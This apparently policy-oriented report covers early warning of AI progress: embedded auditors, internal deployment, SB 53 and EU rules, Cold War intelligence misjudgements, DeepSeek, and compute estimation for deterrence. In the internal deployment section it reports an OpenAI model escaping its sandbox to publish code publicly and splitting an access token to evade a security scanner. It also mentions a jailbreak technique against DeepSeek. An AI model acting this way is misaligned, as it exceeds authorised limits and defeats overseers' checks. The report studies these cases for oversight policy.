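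An embedded auditor might have made a difference at OpenAI, but only with the right access. The auditor would have needed to see security alerts, or to ask the team that noticed the message board in May what had surprised them lately. Interviews with senior leaders would have been less useful, since the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. The scores from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would have revealed nothing about it. The auditor would also have needed permission to tell somebody outside the company, because otherwise he would have been another person inside OpenAI who knew only part of what was happening.

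The Medicare case shows that a government wanting early warning has to name the person who receives it. Even a prompt report would have gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

In the United States, the commitments so far are mostly voluntary. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could keep such a promise and still limit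 its auditor's work as narrowly as OpenAI limited METR's.

California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. A register could help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would not determine what a developer has to show them.

Embedded evaluators could also grow used to recurring problems, as the staff around them do. NASA strengthened its safety organisation after Challenger, but it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after years of accepting another recurring fault, insulating foam that broke off during launch. The board that investigated, with Vaughan's help, found that NASA had again treated a known problem as routine, and that its safety staff lacked real independence from the programme they were checking. Rotating evaluators between companies would give them less time to get used to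 any one company's habits, and would let them recognise problems they had already seen elsewhere. It would also make developers worry more about their secrets, so companies are unlikely to offer it unless a government insists.

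## AI systems used inside companies before the public sees them

Public trends in AI progress help with warning only while outsiders can test the best systems. Outsiders can lose that access without anyone trying to surprise them. A company may keep a new model to itself for months because the model is too expensive to sell, because it still misbehaves, or because the company's own staff need it.

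Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system in its own work, before or without public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that staff may use a different version of a model from the public one. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models that comply with every request, but train the public version to refuse dangerous requests. So even after a release, outsiders may not see everything the model can do for its developer.

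### What a release date leaves out

METR's chart places each model at its release date, but the model's abilities existed earlier. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022, but the public learned of it only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

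The gap between the best private system and the best public one depends on the delay and on the pace of progress:

hidden factor = 2^(d/T)

Here d is the delay before release and T is the doubling time. With a delay of six months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the best public system could do tasks that take a person 40 hours, the best private one could do tasks that take about 113 hours.

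| Delay before release | Hidden factor if ability doubles every 4 months | Hidden factor if ability doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |

A constant delay shifts the public curve later without changing its slope, so a forecaster who knows the delay can allow for it. A growing delay is more misleading. Suppose private systems keep doubling in ability every four months while the delay grows from one month to six over a year. The public would see only seven months of progress in those twelve. Forecasters would calculate a doubling time of nearly seven months and might conclude that AI progress had slowed, when companies were only taking longer to release their systems.

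For some dangers, the release date is still the right one to plot. A criminal cannot use an unreleased model unless he steals it or finds someone inside the company to help him, and a delay before release gives defenders time to prepare. The date when the company starts using the system internally matters more for theft by a foreign state, for harm that the system does on its own, and for research that the company speeds up by using it.

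Forecasters can also be wrong about the present if they judge by public models. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold that year at under 20%, though the markets' rules were slightly stricter.

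### The argument for a hidden acceleration

Stix and colleagues think the gap could become much larger, partly because a company could gain more by using its best system for AI research than by selling access to it. AI researchers are the company's scarcest and most expensive workers, and replacing them with software might take it from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Keeping the model private would also prevent competitors from using it. One company, Safe Superintelligence, already says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so the public may never see the systems that lead up to it.

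The next step is that these systems would speed up progress. Stix and colleagues take an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that developers can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. They imagine a system that raises this to nine times a year. To find how long an ordinary year's progress would then take, they solve:

9^t = 3

With the AI system's help, a threefold gain that ordinarily takes a year would take half a year. The example is mistakenly described as tripling the rate of progress. Two ordinary years of progress in one year would produce a ninefold gain, so the pace doubles. Tripling it would produce a 27-fold gain. The better system would then help to build its successor, and the pace could rise again.

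Finally, outsiders would see none of this. Analysts have often inferred progress from new data centres and chip purchases, but algorithms can improve without either. Stix and colleagues conclude that such an acceleration "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

The argument depends on all three steps. If companies used their best systems on research but gained little speed, the hidden gap would stay close to the ordinary release delay. If progress sped up but companies kept releasing their best models quickly, the acceleration would soon appear in public scores.

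### How much AI speeds up AI research

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already relies on its own model for most of its programming. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures, and nobody outside the company can easily check them.

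Neither figure shows how much faster the research goes. The Next Web reports that human review of code became the new bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it. The company recognised this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

f is the share of the original working time that the improvement affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose that 80% of the time went on writing code and AI made this ten times faster. The whole process would be about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the code took no time at all, the process could be only five times as fast, because the other 20% would remain.

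If Anthropic's 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly, the company's research would be at most 1.35 times as fast as without Claude. This calculation is probably too simple, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead and can run experiments that people would never have had time for. But it shows how AI could do a large share of the work and still speed up research only modestly.

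Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal this effect and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The best such evidence so far is METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR's rough estimate of the company's acceleration is close to the doubling in Stix and colleagues' example. One year of faster growth doesn't show that the pace will stay doubled, let alone keep rising.

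### A pause that outsiders learned about afterwards

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of internal deployment going wrong. The model involved was built to work on its own for very long periods, and in May OpenAI had announced that it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to the July post, OpenAI gave some staff access to the model, saw failures that its tests had missed, and withdrew that access.

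In one case OpenAI gave the model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one, and posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction.

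In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions and can pause the work. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It restored access several weeks before it published the account.

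This partly supports Stix and colleagues, who had predicted that companies would discover the dangers of internal systems by using them, and that outsiders would not be watching. The public heard about the model's success in mathematics two months before it heard about the failures, and heard about the pause only after it was over. But OpenAI did limit access to the model and monitor it, which is how it found the failures.

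OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access, but this statement covered only the internal deployment of one model. On the day OpenAI published it, the company's investigators linked a separate cybersecurity evaluation to the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. A government that asks only about internal deployment could therefore miss dangerous behaviour by unreleased models during training and testing.

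The GitHub posting shows that internal systems can become visible by accident. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of them after finding the post during an outside evaluation. Readers could learn the method from the code, but not that the model had broken out of its restrictions to publish it.

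### What 722 manuscripts revealed

Companies also choose to show some of what their private models can do. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service.

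The results are good evidence that the model has unusual mathematical ability. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI has translated about 42% of the main results into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The rest deserve more caution, because the day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others.

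Even a correct proof reveals little about how the model found it. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in remarks repeated in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model themselves. How the model found the proofs matters for warning because a model that solves hard problems alone from one instruction is more capable than one that needs experts to guide it.

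The manuscripts also cover only mathematics, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether the same model is unusually good at hacking or at designing AI systems, and they cannot run the tests that would show it.

Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI has asked companies to stop trying advanced problems on models that scientists cannot use. Their concern for mathematics is fair, but if companies complied by keeping their private models away from such problems, outsiders would lose one of their few ways to see what those models can do. Giving scientists earlier access to the models would serve both mathematics and outside scrutiny better.

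### How large the gap was in late 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays the claim that Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. The sources were in a position to know, but "far more capable" could mean a lead of three months or two years, and the companies have not published scores that would show which.

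The record of releases suggests that companies use AI systems internally for months before the public sees them. OpenAI announced mathematical results from an internal version of Astra at the start of August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The public had a preliminary warning in August, and on 1 September, two days before the release, OpenAI stated that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

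GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding a model back. OpenAI shelved its planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, which was at most 47 days after the earlier model was due. If capability doubles every four months and the later model is at least as capable as the shelved one, the decision kept the public behind by a factor of at most about 1.3.

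The model behind the manuscripts has stayed private for longer. OpenAI announced the model's first results in September and still had not released it by 24 November. Two months correspond to a factor of about 1.4, but the true delay also includes the unknown time OpenAI had the model before the announcement.

Commercial pressure discourages companies from keeping a large gap between their internal and public models. A company earns nothing from customers on a model it keeps internal, and a competitor may release something similar first. Between late September and mid-November, OpenAI released five new models under the names Sol, Luna and Terra, in addition to GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases are only moderate evidence against a large gap, because a company can sell a series of good models while keeping a better one for itself. They do count against the idea that companies have already stopped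 competing for customers to concentrate on research.

The gap could widen if companies withhold models they consider too dangerous to release, a reason Stix and colleagues give less weight to. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that people at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models internal on these grounds. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It would also remove the most dangerous models from the public trend, making the trend look more reassuring as the danger from private models grew.

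### What the law requires before release

*AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most of their definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), however, argues that rules require little disclosure about internal systems and that most duties begin at release. Much of this criticism applies to the main laws on frontier AI, though California's goes further than the others.

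California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. The law also covers internal use. A large frontier developer must explain publicly how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

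These summaries can provide warning, but they have two limits. California's public-records law does not give outsiders access to them, and they come only every three months. When abilities double every four months, a model could become 1.7 times as capable between one summary and the next.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The model that split its access token may or may not qualify. It deceived the scanner but told the user what it was doing, and a lawyer could argue that the episode did not make a catastrophe more likely. The early signs that matter most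 for warning may therefore fall just short of the legal definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

In the European Union, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. The Commission can therefore learn of a powerful model before anyone can use it. Developers may also sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to provide a full report on a model's risks by the time they place it on the European market. It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to a model that never reaches the market. The Act's preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes if these processes are not essential to a product and do not affect people's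 rights, but it also provides that the most powerful models should always be subject to the rules. If a company used a model only to design its successor, it could claim the exemption, and a regulator could respond that the rules always cover the most powerful models.

### What outsiders can still observe

Without access to the models, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, much as intelligence analysts do.

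| Sign | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing capacity and chip purchases | The scale of training a company can attempt | Better algorithms need no new chips |
| Power use | Whether data centres are running at full load | The load looks the same for customers and for research |
| Staff disclosures | Abilities and failures that tests missed | Staff may see only part of the work, or exaggerate |
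| Accidents | What a private system does outside its limits | Victims may not know which model was responsible |
| Published results | Ability in one field | The company chooses what to publish |
| A long gap between releases | A decision to keep models private | The company may simply have run into difficulties |

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could watch for sudden purchases of AI hardware, as analysts already do for military equipment, and follow the forums and newsletters where researchers discuss new methods. Stix and colleagues are right that a government watching only purchases could miss an acceleration that came from software. But researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company that sped up its research might have less computing capacity left for customers. Higher prices, tighter usage limits or slower service could be signs of this, although rising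 demand would also cause all three.

A sudden stop in publication can also be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. His inference was sound because those scientists had been publishing freely and had no innocent reason to stop all at once. An AI company that stopped releasing models or reporting results would raise the same suspicion, but not if it kept releasing models slightly weaker than the ones it used internally.

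A more direct view became possible on 16 November, when OpenAI began its embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These subjects are sensible but don't include the pace of progress. The assessors could usefully record, with little effort, when OpenAI first used each model internally and how it scored at the time. Even if they published those records a few months late, analysts could compare private progress with public progress and see whether the gap was growing.

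## Estimating how far rival states have got

OpenAI can let outside assessors examine its models, but a rival state is unlikely to do so and may have reasons to hide or exaggerate its progress. Analysts then have to estimate that progress from outside, as they did early in the Cold War, when some of their estimates were far too high and others far too low.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Thirteen months earlier, the CIA had sent President Truman its forecast. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (CIA, 1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" that the Soviets might have a bomb, and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

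Accounts differ widely on how wrong this estimate was. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, reports that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, denied that the agency had been surprised, saying the error was only a "few months". Some members of Congress did not accept this. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, and cite the 1948 memorandum as an example. The memorandum supports neither figure, because the test came about ten months before its earliest date and three years and ten months before its most probable one.

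A planner who prepared for the earliest date would have been less than a year late, while one who prepared for the most probable date would have been nearly four years late.

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows the forecast through five versions.

| Date of estimate | When the Soviets would have a bomb | How long before the earliest date the test came |
| --- | --- | --- |
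| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months |
| June 1947 | January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" | 4 months |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 | 16 months |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months |
| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged | 10 months |

As Steury puts it, the projections became more precise but less accurate. The drafters called the first version "at best educated guesswork", but it was closer to the truth than the last, which the agency sent out five days before the test.

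The analysts went wrong mainly by relying on one indicator, uranium ore. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of it, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich foreign supplies. Western governments also restricted exports of ore-processing equipment. The analysts concluded that these shortages would slow the programme. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

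They did have evidence that something was wrong with this view. A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Shipping documents showed three rail cars of the calcium leaving for a Soviet uranium plant. Thirty tons of calcium could produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal.

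In June 1947 the analysts recognised that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they thought the known uranium reserves could not support a project of that size, so they kept their estimate of the reserves and discounted the calcium reports. Their evidence for the reserves was old and indirect, whereas those reports came from a well-placed source, and wartime aerial photographs supported his production figures.

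They also based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project. This was mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that a rival will act as one's own side would. The Soviets had spies in the American project, German scientists they had captured and information the Americans had published. They also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

None of this required Soviet deception, although strict secrecy helped. Steury adds that the CIA office produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

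The Americans at least found out quickly that they had been wrong. In early September an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska carried filters to collect radioactive debris, and within weeks scientists had confirmed the test. An AI programme has no equivalent of fallout, so a state could train a very capable model and use it for months without producing anything an aircraft could detect.

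### The missile gap

A few years later, American analysts made the opposite mistake. After the Sputnik satellite launch in 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country's factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American estimates predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the resulting "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

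In June 1961 the official American estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September, photographs from new satellites had helped analysts cut it to between 10 and 25, though the true number was about four.

The analysts had known roughly what Soviet industry could build, but the Soviet leaders had chosen to build few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better design. US domestic interests also pushed the estimates up. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, generally gave the highest figures.

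The two cases make it hard to recommend a general correction. An analyst who learned from 1949 to assume that a rival was further ahead than the evidence suggested would have done even worse on missiles. Secrecy is not a reliable sign of progress either. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that in 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq still had weapons programmes, partly because Saddam Hussein had repeatedly obstructed inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no such programme.

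Estimates of a state's AI progress can be too high or too low, because the state may have reasons to mislead in either direction. It might understate its progress so that a rival does not speed up or try to sabotage it. It might exaggerate to attract investment, impress allies or discourage a rival from competing. Domestic interests can also bias estimates. A company that wants public money or lighter regulation gains if officials think China is about to catch up, while an official who designed export controls would prefer to believe they are working.

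### Who was surprised by DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and published the weights. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that policymakers were shocked because they rarely spoke to researchers, who could see China's progress in papers, patents and commercial activity. They are right that the evidence was public. DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model in November 2024. In December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed technical report. An official who had read that report would have known almost a month before R1 was released that a Chinese company could train a model close to the best American ones.

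The claim that most researchers were not surprised is less well supported. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes an article in The Cipher Brief reporting that many of America's leading AI developers also professed surprise. Both accounts could be true, since many developers could have been surprised even if most researchers were not. But neither rests on researchers' forecasts from before January 2025, and people who remember expecting something may be misled by the hindsight that Wohlstetter described.

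The remedy depends on which account is right. If researchers knew about DeepSeek's progress and officials did not, regular meetings between them would help. If many experts had also underestimated DeepSeek, meetings would have passed the same mistake on to officials.

Langan Riekhof and Lin offer a second explanation that fits either case. Observers assumed that progress required the most advanced chips, which American export controls denied to China. DeepSeek's engineers responded by writing software tailored to the chips they could get, a method that had fallen out of favour as faster hardware made it unnecessary. Much as with uranium, analysts mistook a shortage for a firm limit when the rival was finding a way to manage with less.

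Some of the reaction to R1 also overestimated what DeepSeek had achieved. DeepSeek had estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. Many commentators treated this as the full cost of building a leading model, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

To avoid mirror-imaging, Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest asking scientists and engineers to work under a rival's constraints. In 2024, for example, the American government could have given a team the chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell to China and asked how good a model it could train. The team might have shown that being limited to those chips was less of a barrier than people thought, though it would not have discovered exactly what DeepSeek was doing.

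Generous and colleagues think AI will make the problem worse. Research by a nation's own scientists used to be a reasonable guide to what a rival's scientists could achieve, but AI systems can explore approaches that neither side has considered. Generous and colleagues therefore want American laboratories to search on a large scale for the threats AI could create. Such a programme would reveal more about what is possible than about what a rival has done. The rival might also mistake it for a weapons programme and so have a reason to start its own.

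### What each indicator misses

Analysts who follow a rival's AI programme have five main kinds of evidence.

| Indicator | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | The most computation a country could use | Smuggled chips, and which project has them |
| Power and buildings | The location and rough size of large data centres | What the computers are doing, and small or disguised sites |
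| Papers and patents | The methods researchers know and the problems they are working on | Anything the state or company decides to keep secret |
| Released models | Abilities that testers can measure directly | Better models that the developer has not released |
| Staff | Where specialists work and which projects are recruiting | How well the work is going |

Each has a parallel in the Soviet case. Western intelligence traced some German scientists through letters they sent home, several of which gave the same post office box in Moscow. The letters helped show where the scientists were but contained no information about the progress of the research.

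The evidence about chips is better than the evidence about uranium was, because very few companies make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. An analyst may therefore have a fair idea of China's total but not know whether one project has 20,000 of the chips or 100,000. At least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner, so some could be in China without appearing in its total.

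Finding the buildings is harder. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

A state could try to hide a large training run by dividing it between many smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that detection becomes harder as this kind of training grows more successful. The state could also disguise a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle train a model underwater on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but that satellites would probably detect the construction or the maintenance ships. Disguising the site as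 an ordinary industrial building would be easier, since equipment could arrive by truck and staff could come and go without attracting attention.

Better algorithms will also shrink the sites that analysts have to find. Suppose a certain ability takes 100,000 chips today, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate used by Stix and colleagues. After two years it would take about 11,000 chips, and after three years about 3,700, which would fit in a site that satellites might miss. Satellites could still find the larger sites a state needed for its most advanced models, but they would gradually stop reliably showing whether it had reached a fixed level of danger.

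### Estimating a training run

Analysts often combine the evidence about chips and buildings into an estimate of how much computation a rival has used to train a model. The calculation has four parts:

C = N × S × U × T

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of chips, S is the peak speed of each chip, T is the length of the run, and U is utilisation, the fraction of the chips' peak capacity that goes into training this model. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips wait for data from each other, break down and spend time on other work.

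When a developer publishes enough detail, outsiders can check its figures. DeepSeek reported that the main stage of V3's training took 2.66 million hours of chip time. At their standard peak speed, the chips could have done about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. A separate estimate based on the model's size and the amount of training text gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The two agree if the chips averaged about 35% of their peak speed, which is believable.

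Analysts have no such check on a secret programme. Suppose satellite images and shipping records suggest that a rival has used between 20,000 and 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 90 days. Analysts do not know how efficiently the chips worked together or how many were serving ordinary customers, so they estimate utilisation at between 10% and 50%.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
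| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Peak speed, operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 10% | 50% |
| Length of run | 90 days | 90 days |
| Total operations | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

The high estimate is 25 times the low one, even with the speed and length of the run taken as known. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a factor of 25 is two years of progress. The same evidence could therefore fit a rival that was level with the leaders or two years behind.

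The full range is somewhat pessimistic, because its extremes require both guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and each fivefold range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the 90% range for the total is closer to tenfold. But the errors may not be independent, since an analyst who mistook a commercial data centre for a research site would probably overestimate both the chips and their utilisation.

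Even if analysts knew exactly how much computation a rival had used to train a model, they could not tell from that what the model could do. A rival whose algorithms were a year ahead could get the same result with about a third of the computation. Evidence about computation is most useful for ruling things out. If a country clearly had too few chips to train a certain kind of model, even with the best known methods, an analyst could be fairly confident that it had not done so. The analysts of 1947 reasoned this way about uranium, but they were too confident in the supply figure.

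### How far behind the released models are

Models that a rival has released give much better evidence, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI estimates that the best models with published weights are about four months behind the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the leading systems can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

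These figures are only a rough guide to China's position. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, as AI Frontiers notes. But a model with published weights can come from any country, and a Chinese company can keep its best model private. A released model therefore gives only a lower bound on what its developer can do.

It might seem to follow that China must be closer to the leaders than the published lag suggests, but American companies have unreleased models too. The lag between the best private models is:

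private lag = public lag + a − b

Here *a* is how long the American developer waits before releasing a model, and *b* is how long the Chinese developer waits. The table starts from a public lag of four months.

| American delay | Chinese delay | Position of the best private Chinese model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1 month | 4 months behind |
| 3 months | 1 month | 6 months behind |
| 1 month | 5 months | Level |
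| 1 month | 8 months | 3 months ahead |

The American government could learn the first delay by asking its own companies. It would need spies, defectors or an unusually frank rival to learn the second. Failing that, it could watch for a sudden halt in publication, like the one that alerted the physicist Flyorov in 1942. The Soviet Union offered no such clue in the 1940s, because open discussion of its atomic research had already stopped when the war began.

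The US government also tests Chinese models itself. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every test, and solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

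No American analyst in 1948 could have examined a Soviet reactor so closely. But analysts cannot convert a 20% difference in completed tasks directly into months of lag, and the results are better evidence about DeepSeek's released products than about its private research. The figures on malicious requests matter for judging the danger from criminals, but not for estimating how far behind DeepSeek was. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominated. His department may well have tested the models fairly, but it had an interest in that conclusion. An official who remembered only Lutnick's claim would have been badly prepared for the next Chinese release.

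### Deterrence that depends on seeing

Uncertainty about a rival's progress becomes much more dangerous if states plan to act on their estimates. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no major power would let a rival dominate everyone else by building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. A state that expected this to happen would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. The threat can work only if states can see each other's projects well enough to know when to carry it out.

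Jason Ross Arnold's article in AI Frontiers is the fullest criticism of that assumption. He argues that chips, computation and data centres are poor measures of progress because a new algorithm could matter as much. Progress may also be too fast for spies to follow and spread over many laboratories. The spying could also provoke a conflict, since a state that steals secrets to monitor a project can use them to speed up its own.

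He says the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and fail to respond. MAIM would also encourage deception, because a state that expected sabotage if it pulled ahead would have good reason to appear behind.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts sabotage with nuclear deterrence, where a government knows that it should retaliate if missiles are launched at it and can see them coming. MIRI, in *Refining MAIM*, also objects that the limits on AI development are unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state.

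Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their scheme. They want states to reduce the danger by discussing limits, responding in stages and allowing some inspection. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise limit. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has shut down the American power grid.

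The first part of this reply is right, but the power grid is a poor comparison. Everyone would know if the grid went dark, even if they disagreed about how to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a limit at the point where AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own, rather than assisting people as they do today. From outside, the two kinds of research could look identical, with the same buildings, chips and electricity bills. Anthropic relies on its own models to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to measure how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a finer judgement with much worse access.

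Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground. This helps a state find a target, but not decide whether an attack is justified.

Even a good intelligence service could be wrong most of the time if the event it was looking for was rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has crossed the limit this year. The service would detect a real crossing 80% of the time, but would mistake ordinary research for one 10% of the time. If it raises an alarm, the chance that the alarm is correct is:

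(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

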